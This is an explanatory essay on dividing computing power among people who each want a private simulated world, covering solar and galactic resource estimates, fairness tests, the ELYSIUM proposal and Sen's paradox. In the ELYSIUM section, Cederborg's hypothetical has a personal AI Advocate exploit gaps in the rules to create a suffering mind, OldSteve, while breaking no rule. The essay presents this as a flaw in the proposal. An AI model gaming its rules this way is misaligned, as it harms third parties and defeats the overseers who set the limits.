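# Dividing computing power fairly among people who each want a private world

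## Why private worlds still compete for computing power

Fair division is the study of how to share something among people who each have a claim to it and may want different things from it. Economists, mathematicians and computer scientists have devised rules for sharing land, inheritances and time on a shared computer. The same questions would arise if an artificial intelligence someday ran the world's computers and had to decide how much computing power each person gets.

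The case starts from the assumption that the AI system is aligned, meaning that it does what the people it serves want. Each of them asks it for a private world, which is an environment, usually simulated, that is shaped to one person's wishes and closed to others unless that person lets them in. One person might ask for a quiet fishing village and another for a galaxy of warring empires.

Private worlds remove one kind of conflict, which arises because people who share a world have to agree on its laws, customs and surroundings, and some of their wishes are incompatible. *Personal Universes* (Yampolskiy, 2019) proposed a simulated universe for each person because merging everyone's values into one set looked close to impossible. With separate worlds, one person can have a village and another can have empires, and neither has to put up with the other's taste.

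Private worlds all draw on the same physical resources. Energy used to run one world cannot also run another, and the same is true of the matter in the processors and the hours of running time. Yampolskiy lists the allocation of resources between the universes as an open concern but does not discuss it further. The system therefore needs a rule that gives each claimant (anyone who counts as entitled to a share) a quota of energy, matter or computing power.

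### Energy from the Sun

The nearest large source of energy is the Sun. The International Astronomical Union's *Resolution B3 on recommended nominal conversion constants* (2015) gives the standard value for its output as 3.828 × 10²⁶ watts. Split equally among the world's roughly 8.2 billion people, that is about 4.7 × 10¹⁶ watts each.

For comparison, the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) puts the world's total energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules, an average of about 19 trillion watts, or 2.3 kilowatts per person. One person's share of the Sun's power would be about 2,500 times what all of humanity uses now.

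Nobody could collect the Sun's whole output. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out how a civilisation might spread between galaxies, starting with a swarm of solar collectors built from Mercury. They assume that a third of the energy survives collection, conversion and transmission. At that rate each person would still have about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ watts, some 800 times what the whole world uses now.

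How much computing this buys depends on temperature. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature of the surroundings that absorb the computer's heat. At 300 K, about room temperature, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. At 3 K, close to the temperature of empty space today, it is 2.9 × 10⁻²³ joules. A full share of the Sun would power about 1.6 × 10³⁷ erasures a second at 300 K, and a hundred times as many at 3 K. Present-day chips use far more than the minimum. The limit applies only to erasure, so a computer that rarely discarded information could in principle do more with the same energy.

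The hundredfold gain from computing in the cold requires a much larger radiator for the same power. The heat that a surface radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so a radiator at 3 K sheds only a hundred-millionth of what it sheds at 300 K. Radiating 4.7 × 10¹⁶ watts at 300 K takes about 100 million square kilometres of surface, a fifth of the Earth's. An equal share of Mercury is about 40 billion tonnes, or 400 grams for each square metre of that radiator. Radiating the same power at 3 K takes a hundred million times the area, and that share would not come close to supplying enough material. A person who wants to compute in the cold must either have much more matter or run much more slowly.

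A joule can also be worth more to someone willing to wait, because the same energy could support more computation later. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, notes that the background temperature of space falls as the universe expands. In about 500 billion years it will have dropped by a factor of a trillion, and if temperature were the only constraint, the same energy would then support a trillion times as much computation. Ord treats this as an upper bound, since hardware that works reliably at such temperatures may be impossible, and notes that other researchers have questioned the strategy of waiting.

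### How many galaxies each person could have

The Sun is a tiny part of the reachable resources, the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever get to. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, even light that left Earth today would never reach anything beyond a certain distance, which Ord puts at 16.5 billion light years.

Internet forum posts give different figures for the number of galaxies per person in the reachable universe. *When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world*, a plea to leave people that option if AI ever improves itself rapidly ("fooming"), gives a figure of "order 10". Other estimates are near 2.5, which is 20 billion galaxies divided by 8 billion people.

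The lower figure is better. Ord uses a published estimate of the number of galaxies per unit of volume to calculate that about 17.5 billion are within reach, then rounds this to 20 billion because the count is uncertain. Divided among 8.2 billion people, these totals give 2.1 to 2.4 galaxies each. A figure of 10 is defensible only as a rough order of magnitude.

The number assumes travel at almost the speed of light and no wish to come back. Relaxing either assumption shrinks it a good deal:

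| What counts as reachable | Galaxies | Per person |
|---|---|---|
| Anything light could reach (Ord) | 17.5 to 20 billion | 2.1 to 2.4 |
| Probes launched at 99% of light speed (Armstrong and Sandberg) | 4.13 billion | 0.5 |
| Light could go there and return (Ord) | about 2 billion | 0.24 |
| Probes launched at 80% of light speed (Armstrong and Sandberg) | 762 million | 0.09 |
| Probes launched at 50% of light speed (Armstrong and Sandberg) | 116 million | 0.014 |

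Not all rows use the same counting method. Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright galaxies and assume that probes coast after launch and lose speed as space expands, so part of the gap between the first two rows comes from different definitions.

Galaxies are a poor unit because most are much smaller than ours. Ord estimates the starlight of the whole reachable region at 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts, about a billion times that of the Milky Way, which makes one person's share about an eighth of the Milky Way's starlight. The share is larger if we count stars. Gott and colleagues estimate in *A Map of the Universe* that radio signals from Earth will eventually pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars. That is some 240 billion for each person alive, roughly the number in our own galaxy. Better engineering could also provide much more energy than starlight does, since stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light,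 while matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as energy.

There is little need to hurry. About three galaxies become unreachable each year, but Ord points out that this is one part in five billion, so a delay of a million years would lose only about 0.02% of the total.

A larger doubt is whether the universe's expansion will keep accelerating. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) defines the event horizon, the boundary used here, as the distance light can travel between now and the end of the universe, and adds that it exists only if the acceleration continues. Recent surveys suggest that dark energy, the name for the cause of the acceleration, may be weakening. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) reports that some astronomers are convinced the universe is not expanding as expected, though an eventual collapse remains a remote possibility.

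*Evolving dark energy after DESI* (Gialamas, 2026) examines whether data from DESI, a large survey of galaxies, show that dark energy changes over time. With the first year of data, the evidence for a change was much weaker without nearby supernovae. Three years of data favour a change even without any supernovae, when combined with measurements of the radiation left over from the Big Bang. One simple model that Gialamas fitted gave a 93.8% probability of the kind of dark energy that ends in collapse, though that figure depends on the model and the starting assumptions. If dark energy did behave in roughly that way, the count of 2.4 galaxies would no longer hold, and all computing would eventually have to end.

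### Wants that are soon satisfied and wants that grow

With budgets this large, many wants can be met without worrying about how to share computing power. Suppose that a lavish private world, with every comfort its owner could notice, ran on a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. (This figure is only an illustration, as nobody knows the real one.) One person's share of the Sun's output would power 47 million such worlds, and someone who wanted only comfort would need just one.

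A long life also takes little energy, at least at first. Living for a trillion years at today's average of 2.3 kilowatts would take about 7 × 10²² joules, or eighteen days of one person's share of sunlight. But a longer life always takes more energy than a shorter one, so someone who wants to live as long as physics allows will never have a surplus.

Making copies of people can use up even a very large share of energy. Yampolskiy suggests that software versions of a person, taken from different points in life, could each have their own simulation. If a person starts with one world that uses a gigawatt and doubles the number of copies every year, they use up their share of the Sun's output in 26 years. Their share of all the starlight in the reachable universe is about 10²⁰ times larger, but that allows only 66 more doublings. The same arithmetic applies to someone who wants to fill a world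 with newly created people. The forum post on AGI-free worlds describes a future in which each person designs a galaxy and invites clones of friends to live in it, and acknowledges that a growing list of such galaxies would eventually reach a resource limit.

Even people with modest wants can have a reason to take more resources. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson, 2022) discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that a superintelligence that cares only about its home planet could still use distant resources to calculate better ways of running the planet and to build stronger defences around it. Each addition might help only a tiny amount, but it might also take very little effort to obtain. A person who cared only about the safety of one private world could reason in the same way.

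Olson replies that the benefit falls to zero beyond a certain distance, because the expansion of the universe carries the farthest settlements away too fast for them ever to send signals, computed results or goods home. The region beyond that distance makes up seven-eighths of the final volume of a civilisation spreading at nearly the speed of light, and half if it spreads at about 26% of light speed. Someone with purely local wants has no reason to claim any of this region, but someone who thinks distant lives are good in themselves would want both it and the nearer region.

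Abundance therefore reduces the conflict but does not end it. How much conflict remains depends on how many people have wants that keep growing, and on how quickly extra resources lose value for them. The forum post suggests that this value probably falls quickly, in which case most people would lose little by settling for a modest quota. But a few people who wanted as many copies as possible could use up everything the rest did not need.

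### What "fair" can mean

Several tests of a fair division are in common use, and a division can pass one and fail another. A small example shows how. Three people, Ines, Tomas and Wen, are to receive one galaxy each. One galaxy is near Earth, one is rich in stars, and one is so remote that nobody could ever disturb its owner. Each person spreads 100 points over the three:

| | Near | Rich | Remote |
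|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| Tomas | 10 | 60 | 30 |
| Wen | 20 | 20 | 60 |

Suppose the system gives Ines the near galaxy, Tomas the rich one and Wen the remote one. A division is proportional if each of n claimants gets at least 1/n of the total value, by their own valuation. With three people, each needs at least 33.3 points. Ines has 40 and the other two have 60 each, so the division is proportional.

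An assignment is envy-free if no claimant prefers another's share to their own. This assignment is not, because Ines values the rich galaxy at 50 and would trade her share for Tomas's. No assignment of whole galaxies can be envy-free here, because Ines and Tomas both like the rich one best.

A division is Pareto efficient if no other division makes someone better off and nobody worse off. The original division is efficient because any reassignment of whole galaxies would leave somebody worse off. If Tomas instead held the remote galaxy and Wen the rich one, the division would be inefficient, because a swap would raise Tomas from 30 points to 60 and Wen from 20 to 60 without making Ines worse off.

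The system could also cut every galaxy into thirds and give each person one piece of each. If a third of a galaxy is worth a third of its points, everyone would have 33.3 points. Nobody would envy anybody, because the shares would be identical, but all three people, including Ines, would be worse off than before. An uneven cut does better in this example. If Tomas gives Ines a tenth of the rich galaxy, she has 45 points and also values what he has left at 45, so she no longer envies him. Tomas still has 54 points, and no further exchange would help anyone without hurting someone else.

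All of this depends on the system having everyone's true points. A rule is strategy-proof if nobody can gain by misreporting what they want. The rule "choose the assignment of whole galaxies with the highest total of reported points" is not strategy-proof. Honest reports lead to the original division, with a total of 160. If Ines claims to value the rich galaxy at 100 and the others at nothing, the highest total becomes 170, and the rule gives her the rich galaxy and Tomas the near one. Her lie raises her true points from 40 to 50 and lowers Tomas's from 60 to 10.

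If people chose in turn, in an order drawn by lot, they would have no reason to lie. But if all three had the same tastes as Ines, the last to choose would be left with a galaxy worth 10 points.

The remaining test is the sharing incentive, which requires that each claimant do at least as well as they would with a 1/n share of every resource. Here it is equivalent to proportionality, because the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its parts. The two can differ when resources are useful only in combination, as processors are with memory.

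### Why an equal split is not enough

Fair division is easy when there is a single resource, every unit of it is the same, and everyone agrees on who the claimants are. Each of the n claimants gets 1/n of the resource. No one envies anyone else, because all the shares are identical. Each person has 1/n of the value, which satisfies both proportionality and the sharing incentive. No one can gain by lying about their preferences, because the division doesn't depend on them. If everyone always has a use for more, the division is also Pareto efficient, since one person can gain only by taking from another's share.

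That last condition can fail even here. A person who is content with one gigawatt leaves the rest of their quota idle, and passing it on would help someone else and hurt nobody. This problem is fairly mild, and letting people give away or trade what they do not use would largely solve it.

Fair division is harder when the resource varies from place to place or when there are several resources to divide. By Olson's calculation, a settlement in the nearest large galaxy outside our own group could exchange about 2,770 successive signals with the Milky Way before cosmic expansion cut them off, while one in the Perseus–Pisces supercluster could manage around 70. Two galaxies with the same number of stars would therefore differ greatly in value to someone who wanted to keep in touch with friends. Energy is also little use without the matter to build processors and radiators, and people will need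 the two in different proportions.

Demand also changes over time. Someone may leave a world almost idle for a century and then want ten times the usual quota for a year, and a fixed share suits neither period. It may not always be possible to adjust shares, however. Ord calculates that in about 150 billion years each group of galaxies will be cut off from all the others, after which no authority could move resources between them.

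Finally, people may disagree about who counts as a claimant. The size of an equal share depends on the number of claimants, n, and in a world of software minds a person can raise n by copying themselves. If one person made 8.2 billion copies and each copy counted as a claimant, n would double and everyone else's quota would fall by half.

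## Personal universes and the ELYSIUM proposal

Yampolskiy's paper on personal universes divides the task of aligning an AI system with many people into three problems: finding out what each person values, combining those values in a way that everyone can accept, and building a system that acts on the result. The paper assumes that some method will solve the first problem and treats the second as the hardest. One reason is the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem that any method of merging people's rankings of three or more options must sometimes override a unanimous preference, let one person dictate the result, or let the order of two options depend on how people rank a third.

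If each person has a separate simulated universe, there is no need to merge everyone's values. In Yampolskiy's version, a superintelligent AI would keep adjusting each world to its owner's extrapolated volition, meaning what they would want if they knew more and had thought longer. The owner could be a king or a slave there, and the world would not have to be fair or free of pain. Two people could share a world if they settled on values that suited them both, and they could "divorce" if it went badly.

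People could enter these worlds as software, or keep their bodies and have robots look after them. Either way, Yampolskiy thinks it would probably be best if they forgot that they were in a simulation. That would make it harder to share out resources, because people who did not know about the outside world could hardly object to their quota of its energy, and somebody or something else would have to speak for them.

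The paper overstates its case when it claims that private worlds are "strictly superior for all possible agents" except those who want other people's values to be served less well. Someone whose values would have dominated a merged world would be worse off in a private one, and so would someone who wants the company of friends who would rather live elsewhere. A kind person might also be distressed by what happens in other people's worlds without wishing anyone ill.

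Yampolskiy cites an estimate by Bostrom that our supercluster of galaxies has enough energy for trillions of simulated universes, or about 120 per living person for each trillion. A superintelligence would act as the "operating system" of base reality (the physical world that holds the computers) and allocate "non-conflicting resources" to the simulations. But people who want as much as they can get will conflict over any finite supply, so part of the second problem remains. Yampolskiy also warns that people with extreme preferences might try to sabotage other worlds or base reality, and leaves the defences to future work.

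### Private worlds as a lower bound

In online discussions of AI alignment, some people defend private worlds more modestly, as a lower bound on how good the future could be. An aligned system that could find nothing better to do could at least build everyone a private utopia, as isolated from the others as its owner liked. Owners could fill their utopias with newly created people, and friends could combine theirs. Most people would much prefer this to extinction.

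The main objection to private worlds is that they may waste nearly all the value the future could hold. Utilitarians, who judge a future by its total well-being, could think private worlds far better than extinction but only a tiny fraction as good as what was possible. Suppose, for illustration, that a future with nobody in it scores 1 and the best possible use of the reachable resources scores 10²⁰. A future halfway between them on a logarithmic scale scores 10¹⁰, which is ten billion times the score of the empty future but one ten-billionth of the best score. The loss comes from how owners use their quotas, since the energy that runs one person's galaxy of warring empires might have supported a vast number of happier lives.

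Defenders reply that hardly anyone is a utilitarian, and that an AI system maximising total well-being might kill everyone alive and use their atoms for happier minds. These are good reasons not to build such a system, but they are less reassuring to people who are unsure of their values and fear that, after long reflection, they would agree with the utilitarians. People who changed their minds could still use their quotas differently, as long as the system had not made everyone's first choice permanent. But some people might ask their AI to make them more certain of what they already believe.

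History gives some support to the worry that abundance is not enough. *No easy eutopia*, an essay on how far a rich future could fall short of the best one, points out that many past wrongs came from prevailing moral beliefs rather than a lack of resources. Incomes have risen enormously in the last few centuries, yet tens of billions of farm animals a year now live in misery.

Another essay, *Stratified Utopia*, proposes a compromise that divides the cosmos into shells around the Earth, using the nearest for ordinary human values and the distant ones for more exotic aims. It assumes that people with ordinary values want resources that are close in space and time, while those with exotic values can make do with remote ones. This fits Olson's calculation that most of the volume a fast-spreading civilisation settles is too far away for anything sent from it ever to reach home. The compromise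 would recover much of the waste if people with ordinary values did not mind what happened in the outer shells, but some would mind.

### How ELYSIUM would work

The blogger Roko (2024), in *The ELYSIUM Proposal*, gave private worlds something closer to a constitution. The name stands for "Extrapolated voLitions Yielding Separate Individualized Utopias for Mankind". Every human would have an Advocate, a personal AI that represents their extrapolated volition and negotiates for them. People could pool their resources to live together. A set of baseline rules would apply everywhere, including a ban on unwanted torture and a ban on using a utopia as a weapon. An owner could create new minds only if those minds enthusiastically consented to being created. (Whether they would have quotas of their own is a separate question.)

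Roko expects this to turn most human conflict into a much easier negotiation over who gets how much money or other general-purpose resources. A commenter, james oofou, doubted there would be any negotiation, because an aligned superintelligence "could just impose equal apportioning of compute budget". The commenter added that whether it would do so depends on how AI progresses.

Giving everyone an equal budget does not settle what they may do with it. Thomas Cederborg, who studies which goals would be safe to give a powerful AI, raised this problem with a story about two men, Bob and Steve. Bob does not want to hurt anyone, but he believes that an ethical AI must punish heretics, and Steve is a heretic. Bob's Advocate therefore looks for a way to hurt Steve without breaking the rules. It designs a mind called OldSteve, a version of what Steve would become in certain circumstances. OldSteve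 thinks he has a duty to exist, so he gladly consents to being created, and then he suffers horribly because of how his mind works. Nobody is torturing him, so the Advocate has broken no rule. Steve regards OldSteve as a version of himself and is horrified. The Advocate can make as many copies of OldSteve as Bob's quota can run.

Roko answered that this is a problem only if the Advocates are far more powerful than the AIs that police them. But Cederborg had assumed perfect enforcement, and the problem was what the rules allowed. Adding a rule against OldSteve would not help much, because a mind cleverer than the people who wrote the rules could look for another gap.

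Roko then suggested that an AI-assisted negotiation could write better rules, and argued that separating people would prevent much of the harm anyway, since most crimes happen between people who are near each other and very few people pursue a vendetta on another continent. Roko thought people were more likely to haggle over what rights they had in each other's utopias, and admitted to having no fully satisfactory answer to that.

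### Paying to stop someone else's computation

Roko's tentative solution was a kind of simulated war. If one person spends a certain amount of resources on a computation, anyone else can stop the computation by giving up the same amount. The system then destroys both amounts, for instance by spending them on Bitcoin mining.

Suppose Ines uses 3 units of computing power on a simulated war that Tomas finds repulsive. Tomas can stop it by giving up 3 units of his own, in which case they both lose 3 units. If he keeps his units, the war goes on. They could both do better if Ines toned down the war and Tomas gave her 1 unit in return. Roko expected the losses on both sides to push people towards deals like this. The rule was also meant to protect ELYSIUM as a whole, since a person who hated one computation could give up units to stop it and would have no need to attack the entire system.

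All of this assumes that the surrendered resources are worth something to the person who gives them up. Cederborg pointed out that they would be worth nothing to many people. Suppose 100 people have one unit each, and 55 of them have modest needs and dislike the other 45. The 55 surrender 45 units between them, which is enough to stop every computation the other 45 are running. The system destroys 90 units in total, leaving the minority with nothing and the majority with 10 units, or about 0.18 each. If that covers their needs, the majority have given up nothing they cared about. In Cederborg's version, they then use some of what remains to hurt the minority further.

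The general condition is simple. Let there be n people with one unit each, and let k of them need only m units each for their own worlds. They can wipe out everyone else if

k(1 − m) ≥ n − k

which is the same as k ≥ n/(2 − m). When needs are very small, a bare majority is enough. Striking first would not save the minority, because their 45 units could destroy only 45 of the majority's 55, and they would have nothing left themselves.

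Smaller groups could target individuals. In Cederborg's other example, ten people want long lives but have little use for most of their resources. If each needs no more than a tenth of a unit, together they can give up nine units to shut down nine people they dislike. They can also threaten to do this unless those people change how they live. If the threat works, the ten keep their resources and can threaten someone else.

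This problem gets worse as quotas grow, because more people will want only a small part of theirs, and the less someone wants, the more they can surrender to reduce another person's quota. In the earlier illustration, one person's share of the Sun's output could run 47 million lavish worlds of a gigawatt each. Someone content with one such world could surrender the rest and reduce another person's quota from 47 million gigawatts to one, without giving up any comfort. A second attacker could then remove the last gigawatt.

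One of Roko's two replies was that a group with 55% of all resources, willing to use up most of them to destroy everyone else, would stop anyone from building a version of ELYSIUM that forbade the attack. Cederborg answered that this confuses the Advocates, who would represent people once the AI exists, with the people living before then, who are uncoordinated and have not thought the matter through. A majority might hurt the minority if it had nothing to lose, yet not care enough to risk a fight over the system's design. This seems right, and it means that the designers could protect minorities if they chose to, though the destruction rule alone does not.

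The other reply was that the system should ban threats, as most countries ban extortion. Roko noted that the law punishes a threat by taking far more resources than the person making it could gain. But such a fine deters only people who would miss what they lost, and the attackers in these examples have plenty to spare. Cederborg added that the attackers are not bluffing. They would most like the victim to obey, but they would rather destroy a disobedient victim than leave that person alone, so if they may not make threats, they can attack without warning.

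### Preferences about other people's worlds

Bob and the hostile majority both care about what happens in worlds other than their own. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), the economist Amartya Sen proved that such preferences can make even a very small amount of personal freedom incompatible with unanimous agreement.

*Single-crossing dominance* (2019), a paper in economic theory, sets out the theorem using two conditions on any rule that turns people's preferences into a collective ranking of outcomes. Minimal liberalism requires that at least two people each have a pair of outcomes whose ranking they alone decide. Unanimity requires the rule to rank one outcome above another if everyone prefers it. No rule can satisfy both conditions for every possible set of preferences.

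Two people with a private world each are enough to prove it. Noor is devout and wants a temple in her world. Viktor is an atheist and wants none in his. Each of them cares even more about the other's world than about their own. Noor would most like Viktor to live with a temple, and Viktor would most like Noor to live without one. They rank the four possible outcomes as follows:

| Noor's world | Viktor's world | Noor's ranking | Viktor's ranking |
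|---|---|---|---|
| Temple | Temple | 1st | 4th |
| No temple | Temple | 2nd | 2nd |
| Temple | No temple | 3rd | 3rd |
| No temple | No temple | 4th | 1st |

Suppose that each of them has the right to decide about their own world, and that the system must choose one of the four outcomes. Viktor would rather have no temple in his world, which rules out both outcomes where he has one. Noor would rather have a temple in hers, which rules out having no temple in either world. The remaining outcome, a temple only in Noor's world, is what they would get if each decided for their own world. But both of them rank it third and a temple only in Viktor's world second, so choosing it would violate unanimity, and no outcome is left. Adding more people does not help if they share Noor's ranking.

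More computing power would not help either, since neither temple uses anything the other person needs. The contradiction comes entirely from Noor's and Viktor's preferences. If they cared only about their own worlds, a temple in hers and none in his would be ideal for both. This would also satisfy both conditions if they cared about each other's worlds, but less than about their own.

Roko believes that most people are like this, and that wishes about the whole universe are weaker than the wish "to have your own volcano lair all to yourself". People plausibly do care more about their own world than about any one other person's. But there would be about 8.2 billion worlds, so someone who cared about each of the others only a millionth as much as about their own would still care roughly 8,000 times as much about all the others combined as about their own.

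### Ignoring the preferences, hiding the worlds or trading

One escape is to disregard preferences about other people's worlds. Yampolskiy does this in part by leaving people who want others to do worse out of the claim that private worlds are better for everyone. A more precise version, from the same online discussions as the lower-bound argument, uses two rounds of bargaining. Write u(x, z) for how much a person values having experience x while everyone else has experiences z. The first round replaces this with

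v(x) = the maximum of u(x, z) over all possible z

The system treats each person as if everyone else were already living exactly as that person would like. Noor then bargains only for her own temple and Viktor only for a world without one, and both get what they ask for. A second round uses their real preferences, but the result of the first round stands unless they agree on something better.

The order of the rounds matters because an ordinary bargain can go badly for unpopular people. Nash bargaining, a standard method, maximises the product of everyone's gains over having no agreement. If the alternative to agreement is extinction and millions of people want to punish one notorious person, that person may end up only slightly better off than dead. Using two rounds secures each person's own world before anyone else's feelings about it count.

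The method has trouble with OldSteve, however. If the experience Bob wants includes a detailed simulation of Steve in pain, the formula cannot treat Bob's experience as separate from that of a copy of Steve. People would also have an incentive to misreport their preferences in either round.

Ignoring such preferences also faces a philosophical objection. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* argues that a version of Sen's paradox arises for the republican idea of freedom, on which people are free only if nobody else has arbitrary power over them. It also argues that the problem is not easily solved by assuming that people lack the troublesome preferences. Steve is hardly secure if he is safe only because his neighbours happen not to care about heretics.

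Another proposed solution is to hide people from one another. Roko proposed a "cosmic block", which would let a person stop some or all other utopias from knowing about them, except through agreed tests, such as whether torture is happening. Roko later added that even Bob's Advocate should not know that Steve exists. Cederborg replied that this would mean deleting a large part of people's memories. Bob would have to forget Steve, every conversation about Steve, and perhaps why he once fell out with a friend over Steve. The Advocate would then have to work out what Bob really wants from a damaged record of his life. It would still aim to punish heretics, and could look for traces that Steve had left on other people.

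The block could leave victims worse off. If Steve cannot see into Bob's world, he never learns about OldSteve and cannot pay to stop the computation. The agreed test would not detect OldSteve's misery either, because it does not count as torture. Roko conceded there is no neat boundary here, and suggested relying on informed consent, backed by tests of how much of a mind's existence is miserable.

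A theory that takes people's different points of view into account may not resolve disputes over what counts as harm, or as a version of Steve. According to Mapping Ignorance, a science website, the philosopher Hun Chung extended Sen's theorem to people who describe the same events differently and proved that the conflict it describes can still arise.

People could also trade. Noor and Viktor could agree that she will go without a temple if he puts up with one, which both prefer to being left alone. This would respect their rights, because each chose to give something up. More ordinary bargains would be easier to like. For example, two owners could each agree to remove something from their own world that hardly matters to them but repels the other.

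Trade of this kind conflicts with secrecy, since Noor needs a way to check that Viktor has kept his temple. It also depends on what happens if the talks fail. Under the two-round method, people who reach no agreement keep the worlds they wanted for themselves. Under the destruction rule, a group with modest needs can open the talks by threatening to shut down the other side's worlds, so its victims may make concessions just to be left alone. Cederborg gives a similar warning about an earlier proposal in which one randomly chosen person would decide everything if no agreement were reached. This would give more bargaining power to anyone who enjoys hurting others, because everybody else will make concessions to avoid the chance of that person being chosen.

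Cederborg suggests giving each person influence, before any bargaining begins, over which preferences about them a powerful AI may adopt. Steve could then have a say in whether Bob's Advocate adopts a preference for punishing him. Roko objected that influence over the preferences of a single AI would cause much more conflict than control over separate places. The suggestion would also mean that Bob's Advocate no longer fully represented Bob, who sincerely believes that heretics deserve punishment.

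## Equal quotas of future compute, newcomers and copies

A simple way to divide computing power is to give everyone alive the same amount and let them spend it as they like. A contributor to an online AI alignment discussion proposed this, saying everyone now alive should start with "a generally equal share of the future lightcone's compute". The future lightcone is everything a signal sent from here could ever reach, so the proposal covers all the computing power that reachable resources could support. One person might run a single private world for as long as physics allows, and another might spend everything on creating new people.

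Another forum member, jacob_cannell, replied by comparing this to American colonists dividing up all future wealth in 1700. Some families would have had few children or left everything to the eldest, while others would have split their wealth among many heirs. Suppose two families start with equal estates. In every generation, one leaves everything to a single heir and the other divides its estate equally among three children. After ten generations, or about 300 years, the first family's heir still owns a whole estate, while each heir in the second family owns 1/59,049 of one.

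A defender of the proposal could answer that if people need not die, nobody has to inherit a quota, and it would shrink only if its owner chose to share it with new people. This is a good answer for the original owners, but it does little for the newcomers. People created in a private world would have no say in how many others shared their quota, just as the colonists' great-grandchildren had no say in how many cousins they had.

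The same reply argues that even an aligned superintelligence would have to give more to the people who did most to create it, much as a company rewards its investors. This need not take much from everyone else. If 10,000 builders each received 1,000 extra quotas, those 10 million quotas would reduce everyone's basic quota by about 0.12% in a population of 8.2 billion. The size of the reward matters more for its effect on the builders' behaviour.

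The proposal also singles out people who are alive now because, its author argued, they control which other people come to exist. According to jacob_cannell, most of them have no such control, because the few people who create the AI will have nearly all the power. Those creators could align it with one person, with everyone alive, with everyone who has ever lived, or with many future people as well. This prediction is plausible, but it doesn't establish which group the creators should choose.

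### Owning a slice of the Sun

*Splitting the Sun Equally* (2026), a blog post, proposes making the equal quota a property right. Each person would own one nine-billionth of the Sun's output, or about 4.3 × 10¹⁶ watts. Anyone could collect that much sunlight for free but would have to rent more from other owners. Owners would list their prices in a central database, and the state would match each solar company with the cheapest slice available and bill it. People who wanted to run a large private world could use their own slice, and everyone else would have an income from renting theirs out.

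The author thinks that cheating would be hard, because solar panels are difficult to hide, but worries that the scheme could do harm if it started too early. A company that collected even 1% of the Sun's unused light today would make energy much cheaper for everyone, so putting legal obstacles in its way would be a mistake. The pricing rule would reduce this problem, because as long as most slices had no tenant, owners would have to undercut one another until the rent fell almost to zero. But the scheme is meant to support people who cannot earn a living in a highly automated economy, and they could not live on the rent until sunlight became scarce.

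If owners could choose their tenants, a solar company could require its employees to lease it their slices cheaply. Matching owners with anonymous tenants would prevent this, but it would also rule out a suggestion by one of the post's readers that people invest their slices directly in projects such as a colony at Alpha Centauri.

The post also raises the problem of copying. A simulated person with legal rights could run a million copies of themselves, collect a slice for each, and then archive all but one, raising their holding from one slice to almost a million. Everyone else would lose only about one part in nine thousand of their share, which few people would notice, but anyone able to copy themselves could do the same. This works because the state recalculates the slices whenever the population changes. Fixing the number of slices on a certain day would remove the gain from copying,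 but children born after that day would get no slice.

### How the rule affects people beforehand

People may act differently today depending on how they expect an aligned AI to divide resources later. Another online discussion compared four possible rules with this in mind.

Under one rule, people receive future resources in proportion to what they control now, including AI systems. This is roughly what would happen if property law stayed as it is and AI companies' profits went to their owners. A variant gives people whatever they could win in a fight. The best argument for this approach is that people who could take more than an equal share have little reason to accept one. But it encourages people to spend effort gaining control of AI systems instead of making them safe, and the winners may make bad use of what they get. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*,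 add that dividing resources by bargaining power comes close to "might makes right" and gives no guidance to people who want to help the powerless.

The second option is to divide computing power equally among everyone now alive. The person who drew up the list objected that this would make present people oligarchs over everyone who came later.

The third rule lets the AI use resources wherever they do the most good, with no special treatment for anyone already alive. The list's author thought this was close to ideal, but doubted that it would motivate anyone to do useful work now or that living people would agree to it. A commenter thought it could give people a strong motive to stop such an AI from taking over, since the best use of their atoms might not be to keep them alive. Setting aside a small share of resources for existing people would remove most of that motive while barely reducing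 the good the AI could do.

The last rule rewards people for the good they did in the past. It seems to give the best incentives, but a commenter showed how it could encourage reckless gambles. Suppose a researcher can choose between two plans. Under plan A, there is a 10% chance that the researcher saves the world and a 90% chance that everyone dies. Under plan B, there is a 15% chance that someone else saves the world and an 85% chance that everyone dies. If a saviour receives S quotas and everyone else who survives receives one, a selfish researcher who values every quota equally will choose plan A when

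0.10 × S > 0.15 × 1

or whenever S is greater than 1.5. The researcher would pay nothing for failure, because nobody would be left to impose a penalty. With a reward of a thousand quotas, the researcher would accept a plan even if it had only a hundredth of plan B's chance of success.

With equal quotas, S is 1 and the selfish choice is plan B. People who care only about their own share will want whichever plan is most likely to keep everyone alive, an advantage of equal division that participants in the discussion overlooked. A small bonus for builders would preserve most of this benefit, and one commenter suggested capping rewards at a fairly low level.

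Another suggestion was to start everyone with one share and reduce it for people who endanger the world. Someone whose actions killed everyone in two-thirds of possible futures would keep only a third of a share. But the outcome of a gamble with an AI system may depend on a fact that is the same in nearly all of those futures, such as whether a particular design is safe. If the design is safe, the gambler will have killed everyone in hardly any of them and will keep almost a full share. A fair penalty would have to depend on what the gambler had good reason to believe at the time.

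### Whether later people have a claim

One participant in that discussion defended the equal division against the charge of oligarchy, arguing that it makes sense for people alive now to pursue what they care about. On this view, utilitarians who want to create a vast number of happy people should use their own quotas. Taking compute from everyone else's quotas would be a refusal to cooperate, and would invite others to refuse in turn. The participant did not worry that people would rush to have like-minded children before the cutoff, because there would be too little time for it to matter much.

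A critic replied by citing the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, under which people choose rules without knowing their place in society. The critic argued that someone who did not know whether they would be born early or late would be foolish to give everything to people born early.

The defender saw no reason to step behind the veil. It can be rational to help a stranger who would have reasoned the same way and helped you if your positions were reversed. But later people may have very different minds, perhaps because they have modified themselves, and then the positions are not really interchangeable. The defender added that a superintelligent AI acting for the defender would find and follow any sound argument for sharing with later people, so there was no need to promise anything now.

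This shows that a self-interested person can reasonably decline to use the veil, but not that the equal division is fair, since people who gain from a rule can always decline a test in which they must ignore their gain.

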